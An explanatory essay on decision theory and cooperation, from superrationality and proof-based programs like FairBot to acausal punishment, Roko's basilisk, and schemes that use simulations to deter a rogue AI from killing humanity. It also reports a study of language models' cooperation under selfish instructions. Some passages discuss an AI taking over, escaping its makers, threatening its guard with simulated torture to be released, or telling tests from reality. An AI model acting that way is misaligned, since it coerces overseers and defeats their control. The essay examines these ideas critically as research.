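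A participant also can't use correlation to get everyone else to cooperate while he defects. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a participant called Dennis considers the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Others who think as he does will each make an exception for themselves, so all of them will defect.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, one of Barasz's co-authors, separates three reasons to cooperate in a true one-shot dilemma. He imagines that two civilisations meet once through a wormhole, and one person from each plays a game. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% risk of death, while a player who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other. Each therefore faces a 1% risk if both cooperate and 2% if both defect.

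*Kindness* (K) is how much a player values the other's survival compared with her own. By cooperating, she accepts a 1% risk to spare him a 2% risk, so kindness alone is enough reason to cooperate if K is above 0.5.

*Correlation* (C) is how much more likely one player is to cooperate if the other does, only because the two decide in similar ways. *Reciprocity* (R) is the further increase because the first player predicts the second's choice and tends to cooperate with people he expects to cooperate. Players who are very different may have a C of nearly zero and still have a large R, just as a shopkeeper and a customer can trade without being alike.

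If C or R is 0.1, her cooperation is evidence that her own risk is 0.2 percentage points lower. If K is 0.1, she values sparing him the 2% risk by the same amount. The three therefore add up, and she should cooperate if

K + C + R > 0.5.

In the donation game, the threshold is c/b, the same as for the chance of another round (δ) and the chance of knowing someone's record (q). If K = 0.2, C = 0.1 and R = 0.25, no single reason is enough to reach it, but together they come to 0.55.

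The rule is a simplification. If a kind player's choice makes the other player more likely to cooperate, she should also count the extra risk he takes on by cooperating. C and R matter only to someone who accepts evidential reasoning or something close to it. For a causal reasoner, only K matters, unless she thinks the other player may be simulating her.

Christiano thinks C is probably above zero but may be extremely small, partly because players have already seen how other people behave. He expects R to have little effect by itself unless the players can reason about each other much better than people can today. He describes his analysis as very rough and thinks there is a good chance that the whole picture is wrong.

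### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can predict each other much better than people can, because one program can read another's source code. Suppose each player submits a program, and the two programs read each other before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. In his simplest example, which others later named CliqueBot, the program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most 1.

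Even a selfish causal reasoner has a good reason to submit CliqueBot if she expects the other player to, since her choice of program affects what his program does. But this cooperation is fragile, because two CliqueBots defect on each other if one has an extra comment in its code.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both try this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes Oesterheld's solution. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs cooperate, after 20 steps on average if ε is 5%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no other program does better against it as long as ε is at most 1/3, which is also the highest safe rate of forgiveness for generous tit for tat.

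### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that reason about each other's code without running it. *FairBot* looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

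Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate and neither makes the first move. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

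The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and let □P mean "there is a proof of P". The argument, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out in similar steps, runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. On finding it, each FairBot cooperates, so P is true.
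3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code alone, so there is a proof that □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P is true").
4. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove □P → P can also prove P.
5. There is therefore a proof of P. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Step 4 is the surprising one because a system can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P, even though □P → P looks like a harmless expression of trust in proofs.

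A small change to FairBot reverses the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect on each other if they search for long enough, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot. The proof uses the same five steps, with P as the statement "both programs defect".

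Barasz and colleagues proved their results for idealised programs that can search through proofs of any length. Critch showed that two FairBots also cooperate if they search only proofs up to some length limit, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different code and limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. A program that searches too little can make obvious mistakes. If the benefit-of-the-doubt program checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short.

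FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 3 from them when it could get 5 by defecting. *PrudentBot* adds a second test to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program gets against the others.

| | Its own copy | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
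|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, so in a sense it cooperates by staying mild. She could cooperate in return by infecting her friends, but nobody thinks she should. The example is persuasive because people don't care about viruses, but PrudentBot would exploit a trusting person just as readily.

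### What reading the code doesn't settle

Barasz and colleagues say that their results don't yet show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. The programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may need impractically long computations. People's ability to read each other only remotely resembles such an exchange.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program a player submits, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

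Another difficulty is that program games, like repeated games, have many equilibria, including one in which both programs always defect. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games much like the one for repeated games, so very unequal bargains can be equilibria too. Suppose Row's program tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate with Column's program, and Column's program always cooperates with Row's. Each program defects against any other. Row then averages 4 points and Column 1.5, but if Column submits any other program, she gets at most 1.

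Players who can read each other's code can therefore enforce a bargain, but they still have to agree on one. Barasz and colleagues expect agreement to be harder with more players. For example, three programs might have to divide a prize that they will lose unless a majority accepts the same division.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons the same way

Critch thinks FairBot also poses a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same time. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so by causal reasoning either would do better to print "defect". But FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it, so no program can get 5 points from it. A causal theorist can reply that this makes it rational to submit FairBot, just as it was rational to take Parfit's drug, but doesn't make cooperation a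 rational act.

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is an attempt to justify the act itself. An agent who follows it compares what would happen if the theory recommended cooperating with what would happen if it recommended defecting. A twin who follows the same theory would get the same recommendation, so the agent cooperates.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed a paper on the theory for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that these comparisons make little sense. The theory's recommendation in a given problem is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum. Asking what would happen if it recommended something else means supposing something impossible, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that how to reason from such suppositions is an open question.

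Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory makes bad recommendations. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. He prefers a miserable life to none, so the theory recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and his decision can't change that.

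Defenders of the theory point out that agents who follow it do better in cases like the twin dilemma. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow it often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to judge a theory by the result it gives once an agent is in a given situation, however it got there, and he thinks causal reasoning usually does better by that test. Neither side can prove its test is the right one.

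Some arguments for cooperating with a copy avoid the objection about impossible suppositions. An evidential reasoner needs only conditional probabilities such as a, and FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Schwarz suggests that we could also get the same behaviour by making agents care about each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent who gives her twin's payoff a weight of more than 2/3 will cooperate by ordinary causal reasoning. This is a good answer for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't help an agent who cares only about herself decide what to do.

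### Correlation across a very large universe

Oesterheld agrees that the conditions for superrationality are rarely met on Earth, but his argument concerns agents too far away for us to reach. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains a vast number of agents who face choices similar to ours and reason about them similarly. Researchers now call cooperation with these agents *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

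In one of his examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or help create a happy society with art and science, for a gain of 100 by the values of agents elsewhere. Far away, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and suffering, and could relieve the suffering at little sacrifice to her own goals. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too.

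Each distant agent's decision may correlate only weakly with hers, but there may be a great many such agents. If her decision to cooperate makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. It doesn't matter if most other agents in the universe ignore the argument.

Some of those 10 million will share her values, however, and by cooperating they give up things that she wanted too. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 unit by its own values to create b units for others, which it spreads evenly over the other value systems, and that each value system has equally many agents. Let v be the strength of her correlation with agents who have different values, as a fraction of her correlation with agents who share hers. For every unit that her side gives up, it gets back v × b. Cooperation therefore benefits her values if

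v > 1/b.

If b is 100, as in the example, her correlation with agents who have different values needs to be only a hundredth as strong as her correlation with agents who share her values, but if b is 2, it needs to be half as strong.

If she correlates only with near-copies of herself, who would share her values, then v is close to zero. Oesterheld argues that how an agent makes decisions is largely separate from what it values, since agents with all kinds of goals could use evidential decision theory. This makes it plausible that v is above zero, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

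The argument applies only to agents who care about what happens far away, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. It gives no reason to cooperate to a person who cares only about her own bank balance. Those a cooperator helps need not be able to help her in return, because her benefit comes from other agents who reason as she does. In principle this could protect some parties who are too weak to retaliate, but Oesterheld's argument mainly supports helping those who would themselves cooperate for such reasons.

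Supporters concede that it is hard to know what distant agents value or which actions would count as cooperating with them. Some critics think this uncertainty makes the idea irrelevant in practice, while supporters think it only reduces the idea's importance. An infinite universe also raises the problem of how to compare two infinite amounts of good.

The greatest doubt is still whether correlation gives anyone a reason to act. A billion weak and mostly independent correlations can add up to a large expected effect, but this doubt applies to all of them, so adding more agents doesn't reduce it. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that even people who think evidential decision theory is probably wrong should usually follow it in practice, because much more is at stake if it is right. By the same reasoning, the stakes in a large enough universe could outweigh almost any doubt about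 the theory. Someone who is nearly certain that only the effects of her actions matter may reasonably distrust an argument that leads to this conclusion.

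## Acausal punishment and the prospect of being simulated

Programs like FairBot give other programs a reason to cooperate. An agent that can predict others might also put harsher pressure on them through *acausal punishment*, a policy of harming agents who will predictably defect, or withholding benefits from them. The policy is meant to give those agents a reason to cooperate even though no signal passes between the parties.

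### How a penalty could deter without contact

Vera and Tom live in distant galaxies and can't communicate, but each can work out in detail how the other thinks. Tom wants the universe to contain as many libraries as possible, and he could cut down a forest and use the timber to build two more. Vera wants the forest left standing, so she adopts a policy of demolishing three libraries in her own galaxy if Tom cuts it down. Tom predicts this and sees that cutting down the forest would leave the universe with one fewer library, so he doesn't do it. Vera predicts his choice, so she never demolishes any libraries.

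This works only if each can predict the other, but the predictions needn't be perfect. Vera gains nothing by adopting the policy unless Tom can tell that she has, and she can't make the penalty depend on his choice unless she can tell what he would do. Suppose the probability Tom assigns to the penalty is higher by q if he fells the forest than if he doesn't. He then expects to lose 3q libraries and gain 2 by felling it, so the policy deters him when q is above 2/3. A strictly causal reasoner would fell the forest anyway, because nothing he does affects Vera's libraries.

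Vera could create the same incentive without threatening harm. The table compares how three policies would change the number of libraries in her galaxy.

| Vera's policy | If Tom spares the forest | If Tom fells it | If Vera had never thought about Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a benefit | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Offer a payment | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Threaten harm | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Under every policy, felling the forest leaves Tom with three fewer libraries than sparing it would. But an offer can leave him better off than if Vera had never thought about him, whereas a threat can leave him worse off and never better off. Vera has to make a sacrifice for an offer if it works, but for a threat only if it fails. Tom can most easily believe that she would withhold a benefit, because doing so saves her the work of building.

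### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat of this kind is Roko's basilisk, named after the user who posted it on the internet forum LessWrong in 2010. In the argument, a future superintelligent AI, perhaps a benevolent one, punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. The AI can't change the past, but people who predict the punishment might work harder to build it. The threat is called a basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because it supposedly applies only to people who have heard the argument.

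Most writers who discuss the basilisk reject it. By the time the AI exists, people have already made their choices, so punishing them would use up resources without bringing the AI into existence any sooner. An updateless AI might still carry out a punishment if committing to it in advance would have been useful. But the commitment would have been useful only if people could detect it, and nobody can inspect the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. A person who helps out of fear is acting on a guess that she would have made whether or not the AI went on to punish anyone, so the AI gains nothing by being the kind that punishes.

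*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a forum post, gives a similar explanation. A distant agent has no motive to influence someone who can't check what it will do, and a causal reasoner has no motive to check.

Even someone who could predict the AI perfectly might do better to ignore the threat. Suppose Tom never gives in to threats and Vera knows this. She then has no reason to threaten him, because demolishing libraries would take effort and save no trees. If she would carry out the threat regardless of his policy, he gains two libraries by refusing but loses three. But other agents may be watching for someone to threaten. If giving in to Vera attracted one more threat like hers and he gave in again, he would forgo four libraries, which is worse than losing three.

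Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, expects powerful AIs to refuse threats for this reason. He thinks anyone hoping to change such an agent's behaviour would have to be willing to carry out a threat knowing it had no effect.

### Who sets the terms?

Vera might try to commit before she considers how Tom would respond, but Tom can do the same. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes this problem from the prisoner's dilemma. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so programs like FairBot can help them cooperate. When agents bargain, each prefers a different deal, and each may gain by committing to its own demand without looking at the other's.

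Suppose two agents have 10 points to divide. Each can hold out for 8 or be flexible. If both are flexible, they get 5 each. If one holds out and the other is flexible, they get 8 and 2. If both hold out, they get nothing. An agent that thinks the other will be flexible with probability y expects 8y from holding out and 2 + 3y from being flexible, so holding out is better when y is above 40%. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to be flexible, both hold out and get nothing.

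A common answer is that agents should demand a fair share and refuse anything less. This works if nearly every agent follows the same rule and has the same idea of fairness, or if the other agent looks at the rule and chooses its best response. But as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out, an agent may deliberately avoid looking so that nobody can influence it by being firm. Agents that are good at predicting others may therefore still fail to reach a deal.

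Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a way to soften such conflicts. An agent starts with the division it considers fair, say 100 points each. If the other refuses, the agent offers a series of divisions that are worse for both but especially for itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If both do this, they should eventually agree, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. But an agent that already expects the other to back down may refuse to take part, because joining would let the other make a bolder demand without risking open conflict.

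The terms for cooperation can also be perverse. *TrollBot*, a hypothetical program, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other would cooperate with a program that always defects. PrudentBot, described earlier, cooperates only with programs that would defect against a constant defector. The table compares FairBot with a program that cooperates with constant defectors and defects against everyone else.

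| | Against TrollBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperates only with constant defectors** | 5 | 1 |

If a share t of opponents are TrollBots and the rest are PrudentBots, FairBot averages 3 − 2t and a program that cooperates only with constant defectors averages 1 + 4t. The second program therefore does better than FairBot once TrollBots make up more than a third of opponents. Someone could write a program like TrollBot to reward any other conduct, just as Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

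The same problem affects the basilisk. One AI might punish people for failing to help create it, but another might punish them for helping, or for something nobody has thought of. A person who can't tell which of these is more likely has no reason to obey any of them.

### An agent that may be in a test

Tom had to care about what his choice revealed about Vera. A causal reasoner doesn't, but it may still respond to a penalty if it thinks it could be inside the punisher's simulation, where its choice can directly affect what happens to it.

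Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. He learns that his enemies have created a duplicate of him, with the same experiences, in a replica of the base. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and that he should surrender if he is frightened enough of torture.

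The argument relies on a principle of indifference, by which someone who knows that several people are in situations indistinguishable from his own should think he is equally likely to be any of them. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse uncertainty, where a person has no idea how likely something is, with risk, where the odds are known, as when a gambler knows that a coin is fair. Weatherson also argues that they tend to give incoherent results in some paradoxical cases.

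In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested using a similar strategy to deter a rogue AI. His example is an AI that wants only to calculate a number to 400 decimal places and would turn the whole Earth into computers to do it. People would promise now that, if they ever built a friendly AI, they would use it to simulate rogue AIs that might have existed. If a simulated AI tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it spared humanity, they would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulations.

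Nelson thought this was unlikely to work but perhaps worth trying, given the stakes. On his blog, alongside *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he listed six ways it could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered that it might be in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to believe that its world was real. It might also have a goal of never yielding to manipulation by rewards or punishments, even when yielding would serve its other goals. *Message to Any Future AI* develops Nelson's idea by suggesting that an AI could be inside several levels of simulation without knowing how many.

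Let p be the probability an agent gives to being in a test. Defecting loses it L if it is in a test and gains it G if it isn't, so it should cooperate if

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replaces Nelson's punishment with a reward. If people build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they will simulate many civilisations in which an AI takes over. They will give 10 real planets, to use as it likes within limits, to each simulated AI that leaves the people on its Earth alive and free. Since sparing Earth means giving up 1 planet, an AI should do so if p, the probability that it is simulated, is above 1/11, or about 9%. Before it becomes intelligent enough to work out where it is, it has to bind itself never to harm people. It can then conquer the rest of its universe, and the restriction will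 still hold if it later becomes sure that nobody is watching.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, civilisations build AI safely half the time, and those that succeed run two simulations each. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 succeed and run 100 simulations, while the other 50 lose control to a real AI. So there are 150 AIs that seem to have taken over a world, and 100 of them are in simulations. An AI that knows only this should take p to be 2/3.

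More generally, if a share s of civilisations succeed and each runs n simulations, p = sn/(sn + 1 − s). The table shows how large a reward each simulated AI needs if sparing Earth means giving up one planet.

| Civilisations that succeed (s) | Simulations each (n) | Chance of being in a test (p) | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 0.5 planets |
| 10% | 2 | 18% | 4.5 planets |
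| 1% | 2 | 2% | 49.5 planets |
| 1% | 10 | 9% | 9.9 planets |

Running more simulations lets people offer a smaller reward in each one, but it doesn't reduce the total. If one civilisation in 100 succeeds, it must give up at least 99 planets to save one planet for each of the 99 that fail. On average, people must give up at least as many planets as they save. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximise happiness in the universe. He would still make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

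An AI that cares only about its own survival might be easier to win over. Matolcsi would always let it survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, half the time if it only spared humanity, and at most a quarter of the time if it was hostile. If p is 2/3 and the AI would be safe outside a simulation, it has at most a 50% chance of surviving if it is hostile and about a 67% chance if it spares humanity. It would be sure to survive if it handed over power and the successor protected it.

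Matolcsi denies that he is threatening anyone. He thinks most AIs would be glad that the simulations exist, and he would normally give even an uncooperative AI a computer to run on. His case is strongest for AIs that want planets. An AI that wants to survive and faces a 75% chance of being switched off may see the test as a threat, although the AI would never have existed without it.

### Soares's case against relying on this

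Matolcsi was replying to Soares, who had argued that decision theory gives a powerful AI no reason to be generous. Some people hoped that an AI that followed functional decision theory would leave humanity a few stars as a gesture of cooperation. Soares answered that such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the way the predictor fills the boxes depends on what the AI will choose. It would take both boxes if somebody had filled them without making a prediction, and it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

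People might try to make a deal with an AI before releasing it. Suppose they can't fully understand an AI but think there is a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe. They expect a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than their other options, so they release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same. The AI's later choice made no difference to its release, so it gains nothing by giving them half the universe. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to make a reliable deal could probably build a friendly one instead.

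He also considers people who promise to simulate the AI using whatever it leaves them. Suppose they ask for half the universe and promise the simulated copies 1% of it. The AI gets at most 51% of the universe if it agrees. If it refuses, it gets everything and people never run the simulations. Matolcsi agrees that this wouldn't work. In his proposal, people ask for much less and reward the AI with resources from worlds in which they never lost control.

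Soares raised further objections to this version. He suspects that our chance of success may already be far smaller than it appears. Someone can be 20% confident of success without believing that 20% of the possible futures from here are successful. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, there would be about 3.8 × 10²² failed futures for every successful one. By the formula above, people in the successful future would have to give up at least that many stars to save one star in each failed one, but only about 10²² are within reach.

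Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are that bad. He also argues that the relevant group is all civilisations roughly like ours, not only the futures that could follow from today. A history that diverged from ours 200 years ago might have produced a civilisation with much better chances and its own reasons to run the simulations. This is a good reply if the AI considers such civilisations similar enough to count.

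Another problem is that there are too many possible AIs for the survivors to simulate them all. One failed civilisation might create an AI that wants paperclips, and another one that wants gold obelisks. Soares argues that an AI should therefore think it extremely unlikely that anyone has simulated its particular kind. Matolcsi replies that the simulated AIs don't have to match the real ones. He imagines two very different AIs, one real and one simulated, neither of which can tell whether it is the simulated one. Both would give up one planet for the chance of ten. The details of an AI's world may be surprising, but they would be just as surprising if the world were real, so they don't change p.

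Matolcsi seems right if an AI is no better than its simulators at judging which AIs are likely to arise naturally. If it is much better, many simulations would look implausible to it, and a real AI could be more confident that it was real. The two men disagreed so strongly that each offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would take his side.

Even if an infinite universe contained infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures, those totals wouldn't determine the ratio between them. There are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many multiples of 1,000, yet a number drawn at random from the first million is 500 times as likely to be even as to be a multiple of 1,000. The infinite totals therefore don't support the conclusion of Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, that the two sides would have equal bargaining power.

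An AI might also be able to tell a test from reality, and the incentive would then disappear when it mattered.

Soares also doubts that survivors would spend their resources this way. He thinks it more likely that an AI would store copies of human minds to sell to aliens, who might want them for good or bad reasons. According to Matolcsi, Soares grudgingly accepted that a deal with more successful worlds might work. Matolcsi doesn't claim that his proposal would reliably save people. An AI in a hurry might kill a large share of humanity while taking over, because making sure it won would matter more to it than the extra planets it could earn by being careful. Both men think people should try to prevent a takeover by ordinary means.

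### What would the testers want?

An AI that believes it is in a simulation still has to guess what behaviour the simulators would reward. They might want it to protect people, or they might want to see how efficiently it can make paperclips. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a civilisation like ours are the most likely to simulate our situation. That is plausible, but his estimate of p includes only simulators who reward sparing humanity. If others reward the opposite, they weaken the incentive to spare us, as TrollBots weaken the incentive that PrudentBots provide.

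Simulations can also be used to threaten people. In a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, an AI locked in a computer tells its guard that it is simulating a million copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. Every copy hears the same threat, so by the principle of indifference, the guard should be almost certain that he is a copy, and he seems to have a strong reason to obey. But if guards reliably refuse, the AI has no reason to create the copies.

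*Karma Tests* proposes a broader test. People would simulate many kinds of powerful agents and deceive them about logic itself, so that they were sure nobody could challenge them. Those that treated weaker agents well would be rewarded. Unkind agents would get less but wouldn't be punished harshly, because the simulators might be in a test themselves. The post argues that even a remote chance of such a test could persuade an AI to spend a billionth of its resources on kindness. For an AI with 10²² stars, that would be 10 trillion stars. If this worked, it could protect those too weak to retaliate, even if they weren't useful.

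Matolcsi doubted that an AI could work out whom to be kind to, because the simulators might care about people, octopuses or even rocks. The post's author answered that it should help every weaker agent, since there is room for all of them. Matolcsi replied that room might run out if the AI had to count enough things as agents, and that beings with a different logic might not value kindness at all. He suggested starting with worlds that resemble our own, where it is easier to guess what others want, and moving outwards.

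Andrew Critch, whose work on FairBot appears above, thinks that people focus too much on deals between particular pairs of distant agents. Simulating another civilisation takes an enormous amount of computation, especially if it is simulating ours in return. Reasoning about what a great many civilisations would accept is much easier. An agent that follows a widely shared norm can expect many others to respond well to it, whereas a bargain with a paperclip maker interests only the paperclip maker. Agents can also help to shape the norms, for instance by refusing certain kinds of deal.

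Critch calls this *acausal normalcy* because he expects the norms to be fairly ordinary. He thinks many of them concern boundaries. For example, a civilisation should ask before visiting another's planet, just as a person should ask before entering someone's home. Strangers can converge on such rules more easily than on rules about fashion, because cells, people and countries all depend on boundaries. In his view, moral philosophers have been doing something like this reasoning for centuries. He thinks that fear of the basilisk comes from focusing on the worst possible deals, and that careful thought dispels it.

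Instead of settling on norms of this kind, distant civilisations might combine all their goals into one and pursue that. Critch replies that they would still need rules for combining them, because otherwise an agent could exaggerate its wishes to get a larger share. A more serious worry is that most powerful agents may be AIs that escaped their makers' control, and they might agree on norms that people would dislike. Even if the norms are good, Critch strongly suspects that they aren't compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

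## How language-model agents respond to these incentives

Experiments on people rarely isolate instrumental cooperation, because players bring their own sense of fairness. With a language model, a researcher can at least specify the goal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points, then changed the rules of the game to see when the models would cooperate. The six were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash in two settings, with and without reasoning before each answer.

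### Selfish instructions under different rules

The models played four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a public goods game, three players each chose whether to keep a point or put it into a fund that gave everyone half a point for each point in it. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both got that many points. If not, the player with the lower number got that number plus 2, and the other got the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so selfish players who think it through both name 2. In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest more money with another, who chose at the same time whether to share the returns.

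Tewolde and colleagues ran each game once with no help, then under several mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% and saw their last three rounds. The grim trigger threshold for this prisoner's dilemma is 50%, so cooperation could easily be an equilibrium.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
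- **Mediation.** Players could hand their move to a mediator whose plan everyone could read. A good plan is to cooperate if everybody hands over their move, and otherwise to defect on behalf of those who did.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree to payments that depended on their moves.

A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player must give the other 3 points if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each gets 3. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector keeps 2 of her 5 points and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

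The table puts the average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
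| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, nearly all the models almost always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

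Contracts and mediation did best, but both need someone to ensure that the payments go through or the mediator follows its plan. Each model proposed its own design for a contract or mediator, and the models voted on which to use. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen sometimes failed to hand their move to a mediator when doing so would have raised their payoff.

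Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models wrote down. Even when a model cooperated, the most common reasons were maximising its own payoff and finding an equilibrium. This is good evidence that current models can recognise when cooperation raises their own payoff, but it doesn't show what they would do without the instruction to be selfish.

### Why selection favoured cooperation

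In the simulation, the six models began with equal shares of a population. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than the others gained share, as if users were switching to them. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, this shift removed what little cooperation there was. When the game was repeated, the shift raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99.

The reason is easier to see in a simpler population, where half the players use grim trigger and half always defect, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.8. Over a whole game, a grim trigger player expects 15 points against another grim trigger player and 4 against a defector, an average of 9.5. A defector expects 9 against a grim trigger player and 5 against another defector, an average of 7. Grim trigger therefore spreads, and the population's average rises from 8.25 towards 15. In a single round, unconditional cooperators would average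 1.5 and defectors 3, so the same process would remove the cooperators.

The improvement was largest in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where the mixed population had done badly. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, GPT-4o and Qwen averaged 2.4 and 2.7 points a round, while both versions of Gemini averaged about 3.5. As the weaker models' share of the population shrank, the others met more partners who would cooperate, and the average rose to the maximum of 5.

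Selection doesn't always favour reciprocity. In the simpler population, grim trigger spreads only if at least a seventh of the players use it initially. The simulation changed only how common each of the six models was, without letting any model learn or any new model enter. Developers who trained models to earn more in these games might produce one that exploits the others, so a score of 0.99 doesn't show that competition between AI companies would lead to cooperation.

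### Why reputation did worst

In theory, reputation could have sustained cooperation in all four games. It didn't, partly because of how the models played the first round, before anyone had a record. All the models except Gemini free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveller's dilemma between 50% and 100% of the time, and those moves went on their records.

The models also punished bad records but did little to reward good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. As with image scoring, each of these defections could make the punisher look bad to its next partner. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a model had little to gain from building a good record.

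Cooperation fell when agents saw the fuller record, which should have helped because it could show whether a partner's earlier defection was justified. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing two rounds of the fuller record instead of three raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54, although showing four gave 0.41. A higher chance of another round also seemed to reduce cooperation. With the simpler record, the score fell from 0.54 at a 70% chance to 0.32 at 90%. An agent cooperating to protect its reputation should have cooperated more as this chance rose. These comparisons rest on only three runs each, so the exact figures may not mean much.

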